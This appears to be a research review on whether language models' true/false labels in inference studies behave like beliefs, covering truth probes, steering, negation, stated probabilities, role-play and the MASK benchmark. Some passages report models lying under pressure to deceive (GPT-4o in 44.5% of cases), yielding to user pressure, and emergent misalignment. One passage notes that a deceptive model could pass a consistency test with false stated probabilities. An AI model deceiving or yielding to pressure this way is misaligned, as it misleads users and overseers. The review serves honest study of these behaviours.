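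Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say that invented statements need further validation as stand-ins for missing knowledge, and suggest using facts that became known only after a model's training. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses similar statements but more cautiously calls them "intentionally unfamiliar claims". *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) adds statements about things from fiction, such as words in Dothraki, a language from *Game of Thrones*. Many of these fictional terms probably appear in training text, although the statements have no real-world truth value. If a probe also classified these statements as "neither", unfamiliar spelling couldn't be the only reason for that classification.

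The third category also complicates another of the study's conclusions. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that the directions for truth and falsehood weren't exact opposites, and inferred that models don't encode the two as ends of a single axis. But each direction separates one group from both of the others, which alone can produce this result. For example, if the average true statement is at (1, 0), the average false one at (−1, 0) and the average invented one at (0, 1.73), truth and falsehood are exact opposites. Yet the direction to the true group from the midpoint of the other two is (1.5, −0.87), and the corresponding direction to the false group is (−1.5, −0.87). The cosine similarity of these directions is −0.5, while exact opposites would have −1.

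### Steering a model along a truth direction

A probe may read information that the model never uses. To test for this, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad gave the model an unfinished statement, such as "The city of Riga is in", and shifted the activations of its last token along the truth direction. They measured how much the log-probability of the correct ending, "Latvia", changed, then repeated the measurement with a shift in the opposite direction. They did the same for a random sequence of tokens of equal length, because a shift might disturb every possible ending:

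effect = (forward change − backward change for the correct ending) − (forward change − backward change for the random tokens)

Suppose the changes are +0.6 and −0.5 for "Latvia", and +0.2 and −0.1 for the random tokens. The effect is 1.1 − 0.3 = 0.8.

With the larger of two shifts, the effect was statistically significant in 41 of 48 combinations of model and dataset for sAwMIL's truth direction, 40 for TTPD's, 34 for the plain three-way probe's and 24 for the mean-difference probe's. TTPD is a two-way probe that accounts for whether a statement contains "not". It was much worse than sAwMIL at classifying statements about new subjects, so a direction can influence a model's output without being a reliable guide to what is true.

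These results are good evidence that some of the directions affect how models complete sentences. But the significance test and the measure of effect size both ignore the sign of the effect, so a push towards "true" that made "Latvia" less likely would also count as a success. The comparison with random tokens is also easy to pass, because a direction that made every country name more likely would succeed. Comparing "Latvia" with "Estonia" would be a stricter test. Researchers could connect the result with attestation by applying the same shift while a model answers the true-or-false question and checking whether its label changes.

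### Plausibility, negation and the prompt

A probe trained on statements about cities could score well just by detecting whether a city and a country belong together. Negated statements can reveal this, because "The city of Paris is not in France" pairs the right names but is false. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on statements without "not". From layer 4 onwards, these probes were almost perfect on statements of the same kind. On negated statements, however, the probes from layers 4 to 10 almost always ranked false statements above true ones. Probes from the middle layers did well on both kinds.

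Bao and colleagues ran a similar test on eight Llama models and concluded that more capable models represent truth more consistently. They trained probes on statements without "not" and tested them on negated statements. The probes did better than chance on none of the six topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in the chat version of Llama-3.1-70B. But they used only one layer of each model, which was layer 12 for Llama-3.1-8B. Poulis and colleagues found that, at layer 12 of the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, a direction separating true from false statements that reverses under negation was still as prominent as one that doesn't. Some of the failures that Bao and colleagues attribute to the model may therefore come from the choice of layer.

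Probes carry over to some other forms of statement. Bao and colleagues' probes beat chance on statements joined by "and" or "or", and also worked on question answering. Poulis and colleagues found that performance dropped when the model had to work something out, such as how many of five listed cities are in Germany. They consider truth directions reliable mainly for recalled facts. This matters for attestation because a model may label a statement true by inference, as with Leibniz and the petrol, and a probe trained on recalled facts could easily misclassify it.

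Probes also depend on the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues told the model to assess whether each statement was correct, the truth directions changed considerably, and some probes transferred better. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) measured how much wording can matter for a different property, whether a model recognises that it is being tested. He tried 36 pairs of wordings, building each direction by subtracting the average activations on prompts that suggest ordinary use from those on prompts that announce a test.

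Two directions built from the same wordings but different items were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995, but the similarity fell to 0.37 when the wordings differed. The correlation between a model's size and its apparent awareness of being tested was −0.82, −0.02 or +0.94, depending on the pair of wordings. Noël notes that researchers build truth directions in the same way, though he didn't test any. The problem may well be smaller for truth, because researchers have less freedom in choosing true statements than in choosing prompts that announce a test. A study that compares several models should still train its probes with more than one prompt template.

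### When the probe and the label agree or disagree

Frequent agreement between attestation labels and probe readings proves little by itself. If each matches the facts for 90% of the hypotheses in an inference test, the two will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the hypotheses even if their errors are unrelated.

Agreement between the probe and the model's answers is more informative on false statements that the model labels true. The probe learned from correct labels, so it wasn't trained to copy the model's mistakes. If it classifies these statements as true much more often than other false statements, the model's answers probably share some information with its activations and aren't just an effect of the answer options. That information might still be only how plausible the statements are, so the agreement wouldn't show that the model remembers them from training text or believes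 them.

When the label is "true" and the probe reads "false", either could be wrong. If reversing the options changes the label, the prompt probably produced it. If the label stays the same but probes trained on other statements or layers read "true", the original probe was probably wrong. If neither the label nor the readings change, the researcher can say that the model's answer didn't follow the information that the probes use. This doesn't show that the model believes the statement is false and is hiding it. A label of "unknown" with a reading of "true" is easier to explain, because the model may just be cautious.

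Probes could also help explain attestation bias. A researcher could divide the items of the random-premise test by probe readings instead of labels, so that a preference for option A couldn't affect the grouping. The researcher should probe each hypothesis without a premise, because adding one can shift the reading, according to a 2025 finding by Schouten and coauthors that Poulis and colleagues cite. If the gap in "entailment" answers stayed about the same size, a preference for option A couldn't be its main cause, although plausibility still could. No published study appears to have tried this.

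## Testing whether the labels behave like beliefs

Philosophers disagree about what a belief is, so the evidence needed to treat an attestation label as a belief depends on which account a researcher accepts. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for belief representations inside a model, and each has a natural counterpart for labels.

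| Criterion | Requirement for a representation | Counterpart for attestation labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is mostly right where the model should have learned the truth | The model labels well-known truths "true" and well-known falsehoods "false" |
| Coherence | It respects logic and survives rephrasing | The labels for a statement, its negation and its implications fit together |
| Uniformity | One way of reading it works across subjects | "Unknown" means the same for drugs as for companies |
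| Use | The model relies on it when producing output | The label predicts choices that ought to depend on the statement |

A representation can meet each criterion to some degree, and meeting just one proves little. Researchers can test accuracy only on settled facts, so a model that tracked whether a statement is easy to verify online would also do well. A model that tracked what most Westerners believe could be perfectly coherent. The accuracy criterion allows for false beliefs, because it applies only to questions the model should find easy.

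Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that anyone can find stable beliefs in a model's behaviour alone. An economist can learn what people think by offering them bets, but a model can't receive winnings and may have no preference for them. Labels are behaviour, so on this account even perfect labels would not show whether a suitable representation underlies them.

Other philosophers hold that a belief is a pattern that helps to predict behaviour, whatever mechanism produces it. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) quotes a version of this view from Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, in which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. An attestation label would then have to predict several kinds of answer, because there would be little reason to call it a belief if it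 predicted only what the model says when asked the same question again.

Sceptics deny that the word "belief" applies to language models. Herrmann and Levinstein quote Murray Shanahan's argument that a bare language model doesn't really know anything because it only predicts sequences. They reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. Evolution favoured people who left more descendants, and people came to track the truth about many things because doing so helped. Tracking the truth may likewise help a model to predict text. This is a good reply, but it establishes only that models could have beliefs. It also doesn't address a separate worry about whether a model's words refer to anything in the world. No answers from a model would persuade a committed sceptic that a label shows a belief, though tests could still show how much of the model's behaviour the label predicts.

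### Six questions about ephedrine

Suppose a researcher asks two models the following questions. Each question starts a new conversation, except the challenge, which follows the model's answer to the original statement.

| Test | Question | Model that passes | Model that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Ephedrine is used in medicine: true, false or unknown? | True | True |
| Negation | Ephedrine is not used in medicine: true, false or unknown? | False | True |
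| Implication | Ephedrine affects the human body: true, false or unknown? | True | Unknown |
| Probability | How likely is it that ephedrine is used in medicine? | 97% | 60% |
| Decision | Should a catalogue of medical substances list ephedrine? | Yes | Yes |
| Challenge | Are you sure? Many experts disagree. | Stands by "true" | Switches to "false" |

Both models give the hypothesis the same label, so an inference study would count it as attested for both.

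The rows for negation and implication follow from the rules of probability. For a hypothesis h and anything it implies, g:

P(h) + P(not h) = 1

P(g) ≥ P(h)

The inequality holds in only one direction. Poisons also affect the body, so a model can coherently accept that ephedrine affects the body while answering "unknown" about whether it is used in medicine.

The decision needs a stated penalty for each kind of mistake. Suppose a model loses 4 points for wrongly listing ephedrine and 1 point for wrongly leaving it out. As with guessing when wrong answers are penalized, listing ephedrine is the better choice only if it is more than 4 / (4 + 1) = 80% likely to be used in medicine. A model should therefore list it if it gives a probability of 97%, but not if it gives 60%.

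A model that has never come across ephedrine can also pass. It should answer "unknown" to both the statement and its negation, give a middling probability, and leave ephedrine out of the catalogue.

A single odd answer is weak evidence, because people also make mistakes with negations and misjudge probabilities. A researcher would need to repeat the questions for a few hundred statements on different subjects, which would also provide evidence on accuracy and uniformity.

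Existing attestation data allow a version of the implication test. In every pair of the directional Levy/Holt subset, one statement implies the other, so a model that labels the stronger statement true should also label the weaker one true. The group sizes estimated earlier for GPT-3.5 are compatible with anywhere from zero to about 200 violations among the 892 pairs. Anyone with the original labels could count the violations without querying a model.

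### Negations and implications

How well a model does on negation can depend heavily on how the researcher reads its answer. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) used 160 items, 100 of them from natural language inference. For each item, they asked whether the right label was, for example, "entailment", and separately whether it was not "entailment". The two probabilities of "yes" should add up to 1.

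The researchers tested Qwen3.8-27B with its reasoning turned off. When they took the probabilities from the first token of the answer, the sum for a statement and its negation differed from 1 by 0.29 on average, and the model rejected both in 196 of 480 pairs. When the model wrote out its probabilities instead, the average error fell to 0.12, and it accepted both or rejected both in only 57 pairs.

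Trouble with the word "not" can't fully explain the first-token errors, because the model also gave too little probability to the same alternative when the question named the other two labels instead. Attestation studies usually rely on the first letter of the answer, so a similar bias could affect them. However, people disagree about many of the inference items in this test, and models may well do better on plain facts. Li and colleagues also cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for complementary statements added up to almost exactly 1.

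A model can do well on negation and still be incoherent in other ways. Jev, a model the company TypeSafe built to answer with probabilities instead of text, was off by only 0.06 on the same pairs. But when it gave separate probabilities for the three labels, they added up to 1.14 on average, though they should have added up to 1 because exactly one label had to be right.

Larger models tend to handle negation better. In *Negation*, Vrabcová, Kadlčík and colleagues (2025) gave open models premises, each with two hypotheses that differed only in a negation. One hypothesis followed from the premise and the other had to be false. On one of their datasets, the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 gave opposite answers to the two hypotheses in 68% of pairs, and the 70-billion-parameter version did so in 88%. The premise supplied the relevant facts, so the errors came more from misreading than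 from missing knowledge.

Coherence can also depend on whether the questions share a conversation. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that models' probabilities often broke basic rules when researchers collected them in separate conversations, while stronger models were mostly coherent within a single one. The rules were that the probabilities of all the alternatives add up to 1, that a broader event is at least as probable as a narrower one it includes, and that two descriptions of the same event get the same probability. In a single conversation, a model can see its earlier answers and make the next one fit. Separate conversations are the fairer test for attestation, because the label and the inference answer come from separate prompts.

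For implications, *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) proposes asking about a fact and its neighbours, then estimating the probability that the model has a "structured" belief rather than an isolated answer. The reasoning is Bayesian. Suppose a model with a structured belief would answer each neighbouring question consistently 95% of the time, and a model without one would do so 60% of the time. If the answers are independent, five consistent answers multiply the odds of a structured belief by

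(0.95 / 0.60)⁵ ≈ 10

The factor of 10 assumes that the questions are independent, and they may not be. Five questions about ephedrine that all mention asthma may test only one association, which would make the evidence much weaker.

### Stated probabilities and decisions

Smolin and Wilder provide the best evidence so far that a belief-like quantity can describe a capable model's behaviour. They used three kinds of uncertain case: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment will produce the higher average result. They took 500 cases of each kind and collected 16 answers from the model on each case. Three were probability judgements and 13 were decisions, some of them bets or choices with stated costs.

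They then tried to explain all 16 answers with a single hidden number z between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. For a yes/no decision, their formula is

logit P(yes) = a + b × logit(z), where logit(z) = log(z / (1 − z))

The constants a and b depend on the question, and b must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. For the ephedrine catalogue, a = −2.8 and b = 2 would describe a model that lists a substance 12% of the time when z is 0.60, half the time when z is 0.80, and 83% of the time when z is 0.90.

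To test the formula, Smolin and Wilder inferred z from the probability answers and predicted the decisions, then did the reverse. For highly capable models, the predictions put 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, where guessing would get 50%. Less capable models scored much lower. The predictions for the best models also remained accurate on kinds of decision and subjects that the researchers had left out when fitting the formula. Adding a second hidden number produced no detectable improvement.

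Asking the best models directly for a single probability gave over 90% of the predictive gain over chance that all their other answers gave together. For weak models, this share was much lower. Weak models also needed a higher probability before acting when the same choice was presented as a bet, an effect largely absent in the strongest models.

These results closely fit the view of belief as a predictive pattern, but they don't directly apply to attestation. The models judged uncertain cases from descriptions in the prompt, while a label for "ephedrine is used in medicine" depends on what a model learned in training. z could also equally well stand for how plausible a statement seems.

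What a model believes may also depend partly on the conversation. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2 reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. Typically, about half of the variation in the probabilities for a case depended on which reasoning came before. A label from one conversation may therefore be a poor guide to what a reasoning model will conclude in another.

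In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter standard. They gave GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama-4 Scout four medical diagnosis tasks. In one conversation, the model stated the probability that a patient had a condition. In another, it saw the same evidence and chose to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

If a model's stated probability of illness is its real belief, its choices should move towards those that suit a sick patient as that probability rises. Once we know the probability, also knowing the choice should not help us predict whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model gives two groups of patients the same 30% probability of illness but diagnoses only one group. If that group turns out to be ill more often, the model acted on information that its stated probability left out.

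All 16 combinations of model and task failed this second requirement. Adding the model's choice to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the illness by about 15% on average for Llama-4 Scout, and by 5% to 6% for the other models. The models did better on the first requirement, as their choices clearly moved with the stated probability in nine combinations and clearly violated the expected pattern in only one.

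The two studies, which share Bryan Wilder as an author, are compatible. A stated probability can predict most of what a capable model does and still leave something out. Three-way labels would leave out much more, since "true" might cover everything from 60% to 100%. A reasonable test would require the model to act on a statement most often when it labels the statement true, less often when it labels it unknown, and least often when it labels it false. It would be unreasonable to also require that the model's decisions reveal nothing beyond its label.

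Yamin and colleagues point out that a deceptive model could pass by stating false probabilities and acting in line with them, and that a model that chose and reported at random would pass the test of leftover information. They also found that models whose decisions fitted their stated probabilities weren't necessarily better at keeping those probabilities consistent with each other. Passing the decision row of the ephedrine table therefore wouldn't make up for failing the negation row.

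A model can also fail a decision test for reasons other than lacking the belief. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a second study by Yamin and coauthors, which found that models tend to act on their own preferences instead of those the user specifies. A model might list ephedrine at 60% because it treats an incomplete catalogue as worse than a wrong entry, whatever penalties the prompt states. Asking the same question with several penalties would help reveal this.

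### Role-play and pressure from users

A model playing Aristotle will assert that the Sun orbits the Earth, and would presumably label that statement true if asked. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested whether such assertions behave like beliefs. They created 15 historical personas, including Darwin, and wrote false statements that each persona would have accepted. They put a statement into the model's previous turn, replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree.", and recorded whether the model defended it. In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the statement.

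These are their results for Llama 3.3 70B. The last column is the change in a truth probe's score, where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones.

| Training | Defended the false claim | Reasoned from it | Change in probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers in character | 14% | 35% | +0.05 |
| Open Character Training | 62% | 70% | +0.12 |
| Emergent misalignment | 56% | 82% | +0.28 |

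Open Character Training trains a model on a written description of a character's voice and outlook. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, makes a model misbehave much more widely. The false claims in that row were mostly about other topics, including historical atrocities, so its percentages aren't strictly comparable with those in the other rows. The probe score is the average change for claims that deny or endorse such atrocities.

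The model fine-tuned on answers in character usually spoke like the person and then gave up the person's false claims, often while staying in character. An attestation label would not show this, because two models might both answer "true" to "the Sun orbits the Earth" even if one would retract it at the first objection and the other would use it to predict an eclipse.

Retraction alone is weak evidence of disbelief, though. The emergently misaligned Llama defended ordinary truths only 35% of the time when challenged. A challenge test therefore needs a comparison group of statements that the model surely accepts, so that we can compare how often it defends each group.

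Attestation prompts don't assign a character, but the model may still be playing a role. A chat model normally answers as the assistant it was trained to be. LLaMA was trained only to continue text, and its prompt contained three labelled statements followed by an unlabelled one. Its label may be a prediction of what the author of such a list would write.

Users can also push a model towards an answer without assigning it a role. Lee and Chowdhary (2025), in *AssertBench*, showed seven models 2,000 true statements. The user claimed to know that the statement was correct in one version, claimed to know that it was incorrect in another, and didn't know in a third, neutral version. o3-mini's accuracy was over 35% higher than in the neutral version when the user called the statement correct, and nearly 30% lower when the user called it incorrect. Claude 3.5 Haiku was more accurate in both of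 these versions than in the neutral one. All these models are now old, so the sizes of the shifts are weak evidence about current ones.

Some movement under pressure is reasonable, because what a user says can be evidence. Suppose a model thinks a statement is 60% likely to be true, and users who call statements false are right 80% of the time (and call only 20% of true ones false). After such an objection, the probability should fall to

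0.6 × 0.2 / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 27%

The same objection should lower a probability of 99% only to about 96%. A sensible model would therefore keep its label in this case and change it in the other. A researcher should know the model's initial confidence before counting a reversal as a failure.

In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a more basic kind of instability. They had models secretly choose one of ten numbers or things and answer yes/no questions about it. After every answer, the researchers copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked the model which target it had chosen. The target changed at least once in nearly every conversation. GPT-4o's target changed in 43% of turns with numbers and 23% with things.

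This is good evidence that a model may have no settled choice behind its answers, even when they never contradict each other, but it is much weaker evidence about factual beliefs. The visible conversation didn't record the secret choice, so the model may have had to make it again each time. What a model has learned about ephedrine is stored in its weights, which don't change between turns.

### How MASK decides what a model believes

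A lie is usually defined as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, so a test of whether a model lies has to consider what the model believes in order to separate lies from honest mistakes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) does this by comparing a model's answers under pressure with its answers when it has no reason to mislead anyone. GPT-4o contradicted its own neutral answers in 44.5% of the benchmark's 1,500 examples.

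Ren and colleagues define a model's belief as the answer it gives when it isn't under pressure to deceive, as long as that answer is consistent with its answers to related questions. They ask the model a neutral question three times and, for yes/no propositions, add two indirect questions. A second model reads the replies and records what each one commits the first model to.

| | Attestation label | MASK belief |
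|---|---|---|
| Questions about each yes/no statement | One | Three direct and two indirect |
| Form of answer | A letter | Free text, which another model classifies |
| If answers would conflict | The conflict goes unnoticed | No belief |
| If the model lacks knowledge | "Unknown", later merged with "false" | No belief |

MASK's rule is much harder to satisfy than a single question. Suppose a model gives an answer that fits "true" 70% of the time and one that fits "false" otherwise, independently on each question. The chance that all five answers agree is

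0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵ = 17%

The other 83% of the time, MASK would record no belief, while the answer to a single question would nearly always look like a definite view. Even a model that answered "true" 95% of the time would give the same answer to all five questions only 77% of the time. Real answers are less independent than these calculations assume, so the actual rates of agreement should be higher.

The indirect questions are probably a better check than the repeats, since a model that misreads a question once may well misread it three times. The classifying model also makes mistakes. When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, their final verdicts on lying matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time.

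Larger models passed the consistency checks more often, and Ren and colleagues take this as support for treating beliefs as a valid object of study. The trend fits Smolin and Wilder's results, though it may be partly because larger models have learned more facts and so need to guess less often.

MASK could improve attestation studies by separating statements on which a model has a steady view from those on which it doesn't, but it couldn't show that the model remembers a statement from training. If asked five times whether the bakery in Ghent owns an oven, a model might answer yes every time, and MASK would count this as a belief. That seems right, since most people would also believe it without having read it anywhere.

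### Whether inference studies need a theory of belief

Researchers who use attestation labels could reply that they only need the labels to predict which hypotheses will get wrong "entailment" answers, whether or not the labels express beliefs. This is a fair reply if they only want to report the gap. If GPT-3.5 wrongly answers "entailment" for random premises 22.5 points more often when it has labelled the hypothesis true, its users have reason to be careful with such hypotheses.

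The reply doesn't cover the usual explanation of the gap, that models answer from what they hold to be true instead of from the premise. If this explanation is right, hypotheses labelled true should also get high stated probabilities, their negations should be labelled false, and the gap should remain when the options are reordered. Most of these predictions would fail if the label and the inference answer agreed only because the model favours option A. A researcher who gives this explanation therefore needs some of the tests in the ephedrine table, even if they take no position on what belief is.

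The inference answers can't replace those tests. Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use requires a model to use a belief in an appropriate role, and deciding whether a premise supports a hypothesis isn't one. A large AttBias suggests that something like belief is affecting that decision when it shouldn't. But a model with perfect logic would have an AttBias of zero and could still believe every hypothesis it labelled true, so a score of zero isn't evidence either way about whether the labels express beliefs.

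Researchers could measure how many questions a study needs. Following Smolin and Wilder's method, they could infer one score for each hypothesis from all the tests, use it to predict the answers on the random-premise test, and compare its accuracy with that of the label alone. Suppose the score put 70% of pairs of items in the right order, counting ties as half, and the label put 68% in the right order. The label would then provide 18 of the score's 20 points above chance, or 90%, and asking one question would be enough. If the label ordered only 60% correctly, it would provide half of those points, and the extra questions would be worth asking. No published study appears to include this comparison.
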